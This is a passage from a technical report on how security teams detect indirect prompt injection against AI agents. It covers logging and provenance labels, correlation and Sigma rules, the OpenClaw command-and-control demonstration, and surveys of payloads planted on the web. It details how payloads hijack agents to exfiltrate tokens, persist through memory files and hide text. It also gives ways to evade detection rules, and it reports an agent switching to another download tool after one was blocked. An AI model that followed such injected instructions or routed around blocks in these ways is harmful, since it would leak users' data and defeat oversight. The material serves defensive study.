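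ATLAS recommends keeping such records in its entry AML.M0024, "AI Telemetry Logging", which MITRE last revised in June 2026. The entry recommends logging the inputs and outputs of models and, for agents, also the intermediate steps and decisions, data access and tool use, installation commands, and the agent's identity. An organisation that did all this would have captured the attacker's ticket, because every tool output becomes part of the model's next input. But the entry does not list a session ID, the user, the origin of a text or the destination of a write. An investigator who already suspected this session could reconstruct the attack from the log, but an automatic rule would have no fields to match on.

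### Labels for who can write and who can read

A provenance label records where a piece of content came from and whether outsiders could have written it. The application should attach the label when a tool returns its output, using a list that the data owners maintain. It should not rely on the model to infer this from the text, because an attacker can make the text sound official.

The list for the sample support system would be short. Outsiders can write to support_messages and can also read it, at least for their own tickets, so the attacker could use that table both to deliver the payload and to retrieve the tokens. Outsiders can neither read nor write to integration_tokens, which holds private data. For each table, the sequence rule requires a record of who can write to it, who can read it, and whether it holds private data.

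Many tables mix trusted and untrusted rows. For example, support_messages holds both staff replies and customers' messages, and a single query may return 49 staff replies and one customer message. The safe choice is to label the whole output according to its least trusted row, because a single message can carry a payload.

Labels also have to carry over when an agent copies or summarises text. Suppose an agent summarises a ticket and saves the summary in an internal notes table. If the summary still contains the payload, another agent may read it weeks later as the company's own text. Anything an agent writes after reading outsiders' text should therefore inherit the label. But the label then spreads until most of what agents have written counts as untrusted, which makes it much less useful. A team will then need a way to remove it, such as review by an employee. MITRE similarly recommends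 recording the source of every update to an agent's memory and keeping earlier versions that are known to be good.

The labels also help with prevention. AML.M0030, another ATLAS entry, recommends limiting an agent's tool calls, or asking the user to confirm them, once untrusted data enters the context. To do that, an application must be able to identify untrusted data. Cursor normally asks for approval of each call, but Supabase warns that users get tired of approving and that part of a request may be off screen. If Cursor asked only after the agent had read an outsider's text, requests would be rarer, and users might read them more carefully.

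### A rule for the sequence

Once the SIEM has these fields, a security team can write Willison's three conditions as a short correlation rule, which looks for a combination of events instead of a single one.

```
group the tool calls by session

outside_read  = an output with the label "outsiders can write"
private_read  = an output with the label "private"
exposed_write = a call whose destination has the label
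                "outsiders can read"

if outside_read, then private_read, then exposed_write:
    raise an alert with the session, user, agent
    and all three records
```

In the Supabase attack, the list of tickets matches outside_read, the contents of integration_tokens match private_read, and the new message matches exposed_write. The rule raises an alert, and the SOC can begin by revoking the tokens. If the SIEM receives its logs a few minutes late, the attacker may already have copied the tokens. An application that ran the same test before carrying out C′₃ could have blocked the message.

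A harmless session can also match the rule at every step. For example, a customer writes that their calendar has stopped syncing, and a developer asks the agent to find out why and reply. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the customer's entry in integration_tokens, sees that the connection has expired, and posts a message asking the customer to reconnect. A support agent's job is to read customers' messages, check private records and write back, so a company that handled 500 such tickets a day would get about 500 alerts.

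The two sessions differ in whose data the agent read. In the harmless session, the agent needed one customer's expiry date, and the reply went to that customer. In the attack, it read the secret keys themselves, for every customer in the table. The rule should therefore ignore private data that the recipient is entitled to see.

The required order is also too strict. The write has to come last, but the two reads can come in either order or together. A developer may have the agent look up a token first and read the tickets afterwards. The token is still in the context when the payload arrives, so the payload only needs an instruction to post it. A single output can also meet both read conditions, since a list of recent tickets contains both outsiders' text and other customers' private messages.

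```
group the tool calls by session

outside_read  = an output with the label "outsiders can write"
private_read  = an output that includes a secret column, or
                private rows about anyone other than the
                customer who can read the destination
exposed_write = a call whose destination has the label
                "outsiders can read"

if outside_read and private_read both come before exposed_write:
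    raise an alert
    if the write contains a value from private_read:
        mark the alert urgent
```

The attack still triggers an alert, which is urgent if the agent copied the tokens unchanged. The calendar session no longer triggers one if the agent asked the database only for the expiry date. Agents often request every column of a row, which would include the secret key. A database view (a saved query that behaves like a table) without the key column would prevent this and also keep the keys out of the agent's context.

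Some harmless sessions will still match. If a developer lists the ten latest tickets and has the agent answer one, the agent has read nine other customers' messages before it replies. An analyst can dismiss the alert by reading the reply, but a team that works this way every day would do better to start a new agent session for each reply. This removes both the false alarm and the risk that one customer's ticket exposes another's. A commenter on Hacker News proposed a stricter separation, in which one model context reads the tickets, another runs the database queries, and ordinary code controls what passes between them.

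### Attacks that the rule would miss

An attacker can spread the steps over several turns or sessions. ATLAS describes a 2024 attack on Google's Gemini, which had a safeguard against using sensitive tools in the same turn in which untrusted data arrived. The researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red bypassed it by planting an instruction that took effect in the next turn. Grouping events by session catches an attack delayed by a turn, but not one that continues in a later session. In another case from the same blog, a shared document planted false memories in ChatGPT that persisted into later chats. Connecting such events requires the memory to keep its provenance label, so that reading it in a new session counts as outside_read.

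EchoLeak would also get past the rule if the trace contained only tool calls, because the attack sent the data out in an image URL and no tool wrote anything. To detect it, the application would have to record links and images in the model's answers as destinations, like the address an email is sent to.

The rule doesn't cover attacks that don't steal data. Willison's trifecta describes data theft, but a payload can make an agent pay the wrong person or delete files without involving private data. ATLAS includes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer in which text in a PDF led Claude, operating a computer, to run a command that erases the user's files. Detecting payments and deletions that follow an outsider's text requires separate rules, which can use the same provenance label.

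### Microsoft Defender's alerts

Some vendors sell ready-made alerts for agents. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, has had alerts for AI applications since 2024, when Microsoft's *Alerts for AI workloads* described one that notifies the SOC if a model's response to a user contains credentials. That alert might not have caught the Supabase attack, because the agent put the tokens into a tool call and did not have to mention them in its answer to the developer.

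Microsoft says it extended Defender's plan for AI services on 2 February 2026 to support agents built with Foundry, its platform for AI applications. The threats covered include "tool misuse", in which someone coerces an agent into abusing an API or a backend system, and "privilege compromise". Both fit the Supabase case well.

How quickly Defender can act depends on the platform used to build the agent. Microsoft lists both real-time protection and near-real-time alerts for Copilot Studio agents, but lists only near-real-time alerts for Foundry agents. A near-real-time alert may be too late when a single call exposes the data. According to Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, alerts from different sources can also take different amounts of time to appear. For Foundry agents at risk of indirect injection, Microsoft also recommends human approval of actions taken through MCP tools, which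 would let a person check the write before it happens.

Coverage depends on the platform too. Microsoft says its Defender for AI service covers supported models that customers deploy on its Azure cloud. The service would not cover a Cursor agent that used a model hosted elsewhere and a Supabase database.

Microsoft lets analysts go beyond the built-in alerts on its own platforms. Defender finds an organisation's Copilot Studio agents and adds their data to a search system called advanced hunting, where Microsoft says analysts can write custom queries. A SOC could write the sequence rule there, but it would still have to list which tables outsiders can read and write, since that depends on how the company has set up its database.

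### The cost of keeping full text

The traces contain whatever the agent read, which may include customers' complaints, medical details or staff emails. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. It recommends that busy production systems store the text separately and put only a reference in the trace. An analyst can then work with the sequence of calls, and only a few people need permission to open the text.

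In Defender, administrators choose whether alerts include the suspicious parts of prompts and responses. Microsoft says including them helps with triage. If an alert omits them, an analyst would have to find the text elsewhere or judge the alert without it.

Storage costs depend heavily on what a team saves. Suppose an agent makes n calls in a run and every output has the same length. Saving each output once means storing n outputs. But the model rereads all the earlier outputs at every step, so a log of its full input at every step contains

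0 + 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

outputs. For 20 calls that is 210 instead of 20. At 10 kilobytes per output and 10,000 runs a day, the log grows by about 21 gigabytes a day instead of 2. Saving each output once, with its position in the run, preserves the same information.

Monitoring teams often save money by keeping only a random sample of records. That works for measuring response times but not for detecting a sequence of calls. If a system keeps 10% of tool calls, chosen independently, the chance of keeping all three calls in the Supabase attack is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Keeping 10% of whole sessions is better but still loses nine attacks in ten. The short fields cost little to store for every call, so teams that need to save money should store less of the text instead.

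A hash takes up almost no space, but it can only confirm a match with text that someone still has. If the attacker edits or deletes the ticket, investigators cannot recover the original text from its hash. They also cannot search hashes for the payload to find other victims, or use them to re-run the agent and test a suspicion. Hashing gives little privacy to text that is easy to guess, such as a phone number, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

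The provenance label is a sensible basis for deciding what to log in full. The application should keep a full copy of any text that outsiders can write, because a payload would be there. For private data, it can record only the table, the columns, the customers concerned and a keyed hash, which is enough for the tuned rule. It can check whether a write contains a private value while both are still in memory, and log only the result. The arguments need care as well, because C′₃ contained the tokens, and an unedited log of the Supabase attack would have exposed them to everyone with access to the SIEM.

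How long to keep the outsiders' text depends partly on how long the agent remembers it. If the agent can act on a memory three months after reading an email, a 30-day log will no longer contain the email. The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it. An agent with service_role's rights could delete a log in the same database if a payload included that instruction. Tansive's tool signs its log and links the entries by hashes, so later changes can be detected.

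Stored payloads can still be dangerous because many SOCs now use AI assistants to summarise alerts, and an assistant that opens the saved ticket also reads the attacker's text. ATLAS records a malware prototype, found by Check Point Research in 2025, that contained instructions for AI analysis tools to report no malware, though the instructions did not work on the models Check Point tried. An assistant that reads agent traces should have no tools for changing systems or sending data out, and the copies it reads should keep their provenance labels.

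## The OpenClaw web-page attack and what endpoint monitoring can see

EDR had little to record in the EchoLeak and Supabase attacks because both agents worked through ordinary connections to online services. An agent that runs commands on the user's own computer leaves more evidence there. One such agent is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. It can manage a calendar, browse the web and run system commands, and it connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a single web page could give an outsider lasting control of an OpenClaw agent.

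### From a web page to lasting control

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which began when a user asked the agent to summarise a page on a site with an official-sounding name. According to PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS case study, the payload presented a command as a harmless test of an installer. It also imitated the markers that separate the parts of the model's context, so some of the page looked like the user's approval and some looked like the model's own reasoning.

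OpenClaw had a partial defence against this. It wrapped some outside content in markers that labelled it untrusted, and removed any copies of those markers from the content itself. But it did not remove near-copies or the reasoning markers that HiddenLayer imitated.

The agent ran the command, which downloaded a script from HiddenLayer's server and executed it. OpenClaw did not ask the user to approve this, and by default it did not confine commands to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the computer. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that the agent checks every 30 minutes. From then on, the agent visited HiddenLayer's server at each check, carried out any task it found there, and told the user very little about it.

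Security teams call this arrangement command and control. HiddenLayer could give the agent new instructions without changing the web page or waiting for the user to visit it again. In one test, the researchers posted a task that made the agent send them the file where OpenClaw stores its API keys and access tokens unencrypted.

HiddenLayer built the attack as an exercise, and PromptRiskDB labels it as one. McCauley and colleagues did not report which model the agent used or how often the payload worked. They did find criminals reaching OpenClaw users through malicious add-ons that told the agent to install password-stealing software on Macs. After the security firms Imperva and Varonis published more OpenClaw attacks in June, the security company Security Arsenal knew of no confirmed mass exploitation.

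### What EDR would record

HiddenLayer did not publish EDR records of the attack, but its account gives enough detail to infer what those records could contain. In the table below, a shell is a program that runs text commands, such as bash on Linux or PowerShell on Windows.

| Step in the attack | What EDR could record | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page | OpenClaw connects to a domain that is new to this computer | The user wanted a summary |
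| The agent runs the command | OpenClaw starts a shell, which starts a download program and a second shell | The user is installing software |
| The script plants instructions | A shell writes to HEARTBEAT.md | The user is scheduling a task |
| The agent checks for orders | OpenClaw contacts the same server every 30 minutes | The user asked it to watch a website |
| The agent sends the keys | A shell reads the key file, and a download program sends out a long web address | A script is logging in to a service |

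The payload does not appear in any of these records. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, explains that the injection happens inside the model, where operating system monitoring can't observe it. But to do anything on the computer, a hijacked agent has to open files, start programs or make connections, and monitoring can record those actions.

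The command lines would be especially useful to an investigator. EDR usually stores the full text of each command, which here would include the script's address. When the agent sent the keys, the shell placed them in the download program's arguments, so the same log could show which keys leaked.

The change to HEARTBEAT.md is easier to miss. In *aiagent-detection-rules*, a security analyst publishing as Kjean13 wrote a rule for suspicious changes to an agent's MEMORY.md file but could not confirm it on a real Windows server because the server's logging settings filtered out the file events. Kjean13 also found that support for searching a file's contents is unreliable across versions of Sysmon, Microsoft's free logging tool. A SOC may therefore learn that a memory file changed without learning what instructions it now contains.

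Knowing which program edited a configuration file can help separate normal edits from hostile ones. *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, a rule from the SIEM and EDR vendor Elastic, raises an alert when a program edits an AI tool's configuration for the first time in a set period. Securonix applies the same idea to Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that adds its own commands to Claude Code's settings file. Claude Code edits that file in normal use, but a package installer has no reason to.

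HiddenLayer's script ran in a shell, so a rule of this kind might have flagged it. The rule would be less likely to catch a payload that told the agent to edit the file with its own tools, since the agent normally edits its own files. McCauley and colleagues also used an injection to make the model change a user's stored memories, which then affected every chat. The rule could also flag a harmless edit. In a July 2026 investigation, Elastic found that a general-purpose utility had written to Claude Code's memory file, and thought the agent might have been updating its own notes.

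OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes for anyone who has listed tasks in HEARTBEAT.md. Contact with the same server at that interval would normally suggest malware, but here the timing alone proves little. The SOC also has to check whether the user recognizes the server.

### A Sigma rule for agents that start shells

Sigma is an open format for detection rules. A security team writes a rule once, and software converts it into the query language of whichever SIEM the team uses. Security Arsenal's *Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a Sigma rule that flags AI agents when they start shells or similar programs. This is a shortened version with simpler names:

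```
title: Agent runtime starts a shell
status: experimental
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  parent:
    ParentImage|endswith:
      - '\node.exe'
      - '\claude.exe'
      - '\python.exe'
  child:
    Image|endswith:
      - '\powershell.exe'
      - '\curl.exe'
      - '\cmd.exe'
  routine:
    CommandLine|contains:
      - 'pip install'
      - 'npm install'
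  condition: parent and child and not routine
level: high
```

- `title` names the alert, and `status: experimental` warns that the rule may still be noisy.
- `logsource` selects the records to search, which here are Windows events for newly started programs.
- `parent` describes the program that did the starting. Its path must end in one of the three names. Node.js and Python are general-purpose runtimes that many agents run on, and `claude.exe` belongs to one vendor's agent.
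- `child` describes the new program in the same way. Two of the names are shells and `curl.exe` downloads files.
- `routine` matches commands that install ordinary software packages.
- `condition` raises an alert if the parent and child both match and the command isn't routine.
- `level` sets how urgent the alert looks to an analyst.

The full rule lists six parent processes and nine child processes. It would not have caught HiddenLayer's attack as demonstrated, because the payload was written for Linux and the rule searches only Windows events. It should catch an equivalent attack on Windows, since OpenClaw runs on Node.js, unless the attacker's command contains one of the routine phrases the rule excludes. An attacker who has read the rule could add "pip install" to the command to avoid detection. The excluded commands are also not all safe, because software packages can run their own code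 during installation.

The main weakness is false alarms, because Python and Node.js also run a great deal of software that has nothing to do with AI. Security Arsenal warns that a blanket rule for Python starting a command shell would fire on every data scientist's computer, and that the SOC would switch it off within a week. Security Arsenal's own rule has the same problem until teams follow its recommendation to limit the rule to the folders and accounts their agents use.

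Those limits don't help much with coding agents, which start shells constantly. In one session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, an agent opened five shells in 10 seconds and the computer logged 64 program starts, while the developer saw a single reply. If 100 developers each gave an agent 20 tasks like that daily, the SOC would have 10,000 shells a day to review.

Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026) is more specific. It looks for Node.js processes with OpenClaw's current or former name in the command on Windows, macOS and Linux. The rule was still noisy, and in a March note on rule changes, Elastic (2026) attributed 99% of the noise to routine lookups of other devices on the local network. Elastic excluded those lookups, but the September version still carries a "Noise: High" tag.

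Harmless agents also do things that look much worse than opening a shell. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. By number of machines, 56.2% of the agent actions that Sophos blocked had triggered rules against stealing credentials. One popular add-on for coding agents decrypts the browser's saved login data so that the agent can use websites. Password-stealing malware also decrypts this data.

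In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site with certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. When Sophos blocked the download, the agent switched to bitsadmin, another such tool. Both are on Security Arsenal's list of suspicious child processes. Analysts used to treat such switching as a sign of a human intruder. Sophos plans to adjust some rules for known agents but argues that others should keep firing, because decrypting passwords is risky whoever does it.

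### Narrowing the alerts

A SOC can begin with a baseline of what each agent normally does. An agent that only sorts support emails should never need a shell, so opening one even once would justify an alert. Baselines work less well for coding agents. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that an ordinary program's code limits what it will do, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on prompts that change every time. They therefore wrote rules for a few actions that are suspicious in any session, such as reading sensitive files or starting an agent with its safety checks turned off.

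Even identifying the agent takes some work. Claude Code and Codex CLI each have their own executable, but Gemini CLI runs on the same copy of Node.js as other software, so a detection rule for it has to check the installation path and the chain of parent processes.

The text of a command can also separate routine shells from suspicious ones. *Potentially Suspicious Child Process Of VsCode*, Bencherchali's Sigma rule for Microsoft's code editor, flags a shell only if its command contains certain terms, such as one that PowerShell scripts use to download text. A similar rule for OpenClaw could flag any command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, as HiddenLayer's did. Some legitimate installers also do this, though, and HiddenLayer's payload posed as an installer.

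The content the agent had just read is better evidence. Security Arsenal offers a query that looks for an agent opening a document and then, within 15 minutes, connecting to an unapproved address from the same computer. To suit the OpenClaw attack, the query would have to include web pages as well as document files, because HiddenLayer's payload came from a page that OpenClaw fetched directly. It would also need a longer time window, because the agent's first scheduled check could run as late as 30 minutes after it fetched the page.

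Matching by computer and time also links unrelated events if several agents are running. A session ID shared by the agent trace and the EDR records can link them more exactly. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* describes a step in this direction, labelling operating-system events with the coding agent's name and the session's working folder and using the same fields for events from the agent software itself. With the records linked, an analyst could compare the user's request for a summary with the page and the command that followed, and see that summarising the page did not call for running a script from it.

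A connection to an unfamiliar domain is another clue. Security Arsenal's second Sigma rule flags agent connections to any domain outside an approved list. The rule suits an agent that needs only its model provider and a few internal services, but an agent that browses the web would trigger it all day. The approved list also includes a GitHub domain that serves files any user can upload, so an attacker could host a script there without triggering the rule, much as Aim Security used Microsoft's own services to get data past Copilot's content policy. Elastic's *Update v8.19.12* describes a rule for domain endings that criminals favour, such as .top and .xyz. HiddenLayer's server used .tech, which is not among Elastic's examples.

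A SOC can learn more about a destination by counting visits to it. An agent researching a question usually visits an unfamiliar site only a few times. If it contacts a site 48 times a day, including overnight, and no other computer in the company uses that site, an analyst should look into it. Elastic also has a rule that combines other endpoint alerts from programs descended from the same AI tool.

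Combined signals can still be ambiguous. In the July case, shells under Claude Code on a developer's Mac sent a password to a temporary public web address, opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed a startup item to keep the tunnel running. Elastic concluded that this could be something serious or someone managing a business dashboard remotely with an agent's help. It advises analysts to rebuild the whole session and not to close such alerts just because a trusted agent started the programs. The developer's prompts would probably have shown which explanation was right.

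### Responding to a hijacked agent

The SOC first has to stop the agent. For OpenClaw, Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* recommends shutting down the gateway, the central process that keeps the agent running. The SOC should also disconnect the computer from the network, because a downloaded script can start programs that keep running after the agent stops.

Restarting the agent may not end the attack. A restart clears the conversation containing the malicious page, but OpenClaw builds each session's system prompt from several files, including HEARTBEAT.md. The attacker's instructions therefore return with more authority than before, because the script moved them from a tool output into the system prompt. HiddenLayer also added a trigger that made the agent check for orders whenever the user greeted it, so saying hello after a restart would have resumed the attack.

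The SOC should next revoke the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, because deleting the local key file doesn't disable copies the attacker already has. HiddenLayer's script ran with the user's full access, so the SOC should also replace other passwords and keys stored under that account. It should use a different computer to do this and keep the new keys off the old one. If the agent were still running, the attacker could collect any new keys at the next check, at most 30 minutes later.

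Changing the credentials doesn't remove the planted instructions either. If the SOC revoked the AI model's key, the agent would stop working, but the attack could continue as soon as the user entered a new key. MITRE defines persistence as keeping access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and similar interruptions, and a poisoned HEARTBEAT.md file fits that definition.

Before deleting anything, investigators should copy the downloaded script and the agent's conversation history, trace, memory and configuration. They should also save the web page, since the attacker can change it at any time. The saved context can show which text led the agent to run the command.

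Investigators should work from these copies rather than ask the agent what happened. If the agent has loaded the poisoned files, the attacker's instructions may shape its answer. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of another ATLAS entry, attackers may tell an agent to hide its actions from the user.

Once the evidence is safe, the SOC can remove the planted text, which may be in several places. In Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, a similar demonstration from February, the attacker added a chat connection they controlled and changed SOUL.md, another file that OpenClaw keeps between sessions. Scheduled tasks reinforced the change, so cleaning SOUL.md alone might not have lasted. Elastic also recommends checking a changed configuration for unfamiliar MCP servers, unauthorised plugins and unusual permissions.

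Stored memories are harder to clean because a poisoned one can look like any other. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw (2026) found that the agent stored text from web pages, users and add-ons in the same way, with no source, trust level or expiry date, so an investigator can't just delete everything that came from the web. The safest option is to restore a copy of the memory from before the agent read the page, which also loses any useful memories added since then.

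If the attacker ran code on the computer, as HiddenLayer did, cleaning the agent's files is not enough, because that code could have changed anything the user could change. Reinstalling the system from a trusted copy is safer. SOC Prime (2026) advises repairing affected computers before turning the agent back on. To make a repeat less likely, McCauley and colleagues recommend blocking an agent from changing its own system prompt, tools or add-ons without the user's approval.

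Other agents in the organisation may have read the same page. The SOC can search agent traces and network logs for the page's address and the attacker's server, and EDR records for the script. Searching for a hash of the page is less reliable, because a website can send slightly different text to each visitor. The SOC also needs to check the memory of any agent that read the page without running the command, in case it saved part of the text.

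Security Arsenal provides a query that checks computers across the organisation for agents that have suspicious child processes or open connections to outside addresses at the moment it runs. If an infected agent connects to the attacker's server for 10 seconds every 30 minutes, a single check has about a 1 in 180 chance of catching the connection. Searching each computer's HEARTBEAT.md for the server's address would find the planted instructions even when the agent isn't connected, as long as the attacker used the same address and file on every computer.

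## Searching the public web for injected instructions

Researchers staged the EchoLeak, Supabase and OpenClaw attacks, so those cases don't show how often outsiders plant payloads. The public web is the easiest place to find out because anyone can search it in bulk. For its April 2026 report, Google searched Common Crawl, a free archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month.

### How Google searched

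Google's threat intelligence teams searched the web for injected instructions in three stages. They first used software to pick out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to classify the intent of each match and check whether the text fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. A phrase search takes little enough computation to run on billions of pages, and it leaves far fewer pages for the slower stages.

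Most of the raw matches were harmless because people who write about prompt injection quote attackers' phrases, and a phrase search matches those quotations as well as real instructions. Gemini's check on whether the text belonged on the page helps separate the two, since a sample payload fits in an article about payloads but looks odd in a hotel's price list.

Many of the injections that remained were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries, which Google considers benign. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that streams endless text.

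Google classed two kinds of injected instructions as malicious, those that tried to steal data and those that tried to delete files on a user's computer. The attempts to steal data were few and crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

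When Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of a trend. Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for that.

### How many pages contain a payload

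In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 injection phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after reviewing them, confirmed that 12,075 were instructions meant for an AI system. These appeared on 9,676 pages at 285 sites, or about eight pages per million searched.

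Few of these injections were attacks on the people who use AI agents. The main conflict was between site owners and the companies that collect their text. Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those were requests for just the model's system prompt. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce junk, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by instructing any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word.

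The counts are minimums because a phrase search misses wording that isn't on its list, and a site can hide its payload from ordinary crawlers by serving it only to visitors it identifies as AI agents. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It doesn't contain private email or support tickets, so neither search could have found Aim's email to Copilot or the Supabase ticket.

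### Live cases from three security firms

Security firms also find payloads in their telemetry, the data their products and monitoring systems collect. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes thirteen cases found this way. In the most elaborate, an advertising scam, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The page's author labelled the hiding methods in the code, apparently to try as many as possible. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a payload fooled a working ad reviewer.

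Unit 42 rates severity by the harm a payload would do if it worked. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database is therefore "critical", even on a small site with no known victims. Across all its detections, 28.6% of payloads were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Unit 42 does not give the total behind these percentages, and the pages that a security company's systems encounter are not a random sample of the web.

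Forcepoint searched for four phrases, including "If you are an LLM". Sewani describes ten of the pages Forcepoint found in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another asked for a secret API key and told the model not to reveal "the flag". Sewani treats this as attempted theft, but "flag" is also the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so the page may have been part of one. A third page asked for a poem about corn.

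Sewani concludes from these ten pages that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon and that wording shared between sites suggests organised tooling. Google's view that most people who write these injections are experimenting or joking fits the examples better. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but people copying a well-known phrase from one another would produce the same pattern.

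The two campaigns Zscaler described in July 2026 look much more like crime. The first used a website posing as documentation for a Python library. Its creators filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. They placed text off the screen telling the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and repeated the offer in JSON-LD, a format that describes a page's contents to search engines. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake licence key. The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling models that the copy was the official site.

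### From a planted payload to a successful attack

Searching the web can find payloads, but it doesn't show whether they have worked on any agent. To test whether the fake documentation could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also done worst in the Gray Swan contest. The agent had no spending limit and used no real money. Requiring approval for every purchase could have stopped all four payments.

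In the DeBank test, no model accepted the copy if it could also read the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it also had other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the copy was its only source. This suggests that a company can help protect its agents by giving them the correct addresses of the financial services they use.

Zscaler did not identify anyone who had lost money. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from such summaries will count some planted payloads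 as successful attacks, and incident totals such as OWASP's may include this error.

Khodayari and colleagues tested a broader range of real payloads. They took 100 pages with different injections, converted each into four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise them. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. Removing a page's HTML also removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so the payload looks like part of the article. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

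These rates are low partly because most of the payloads were generic jokes or warnings. An attacker who knows the target can do much better. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested one undefended email summariser with an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack worked every time. The test took place in Forcepoint's laboratory, so it doesn't show how many criminals send such payloads.

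### Criminal tools on sale

Criminals have started to sell tools for making such payloads. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes generators that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions. They are advertised on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One sample invitation contains a payload, written as a meeting agenda, that instructs an agent to upload financial data and then delete the prompt. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if they never accept it.

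Some of the tools may not work. The sellers gave one PDF an instruction to email out all spreadsheets, but they put it in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint ran the PDF through VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and none flagged it. Antivirus software looks for malicious code, and the file was an ordinary non-disclosure agreement apart from that one sentence.

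Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that Proofpoint had found attackers exploring and testing but no specific attacks with these tools. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated in November that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation, but that article relies on the July research. Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals have little reason to change methods while tricking people still works so well. Barracuda reported phishing emails aimed at AI assistants in October, which suggests that some criminals have begun trying to trick both people and AI assistants.

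### Matching known phrases

A SOC can run its own version of Google's first stage by searching each tool output for known phrases before the agent reads it. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, matches appeared on about 17 pages per million, and just under half of those pages contained a real injection. If a company's agents read 100,000 similar pages a day, the SOC would get a manageable number of alerts, fewer than two a day. An agent that researches computer security would trigger many more because it reads articles that quote these phrases.

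Sewani recommends checking whether the matched text is hidden and whether it addresses an AI directly or appears as an example. The SOC can also wait for a second sign, such as the unexpected file access or outbound connections that Underhill suggests watching for after an agent processes outside content. A match followed by a payment deserves an urgent alert, while a match with no suspicious action after it may only need a note in the agent trace.

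Attackers can easily change the wording. Unit 42 found payloads with invisible characters between letters, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and text in Base64, which encodes words as strings of letters and digits. Software can reverse all three before it searches, but it can't list every paraphrase or translation, so some teams use trained classifiers instead.

The finding that 54 templates cover 95% of the injections may therefore be too reassuring. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defences aimed at those templates could have an outsized effect, but they found the injections by searching for known phrases. The 95% applies only to injections that a phrase search can find, and nobody knows how many such a search misses.

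### Checking for hidden text

Another method is to compare the text an agent receives with the text a person would see. Khodayari and colleagues found that 70% of injections were in places a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the HTTP headers a server sends with the page. An agent that receives only displayed text would not read these injections.

Text inside the page itself takes more work. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run, found the injected text and checked how the browser displayed it. The commonest ways of hiding text were these:

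| How the author hid the text | What the software checks | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| A colour close to the background | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 |
| Another element on top | Which element the browser shows at that point | 1,860 |
| A position outside the visible area | The element's position compared with the window | 1,802 |
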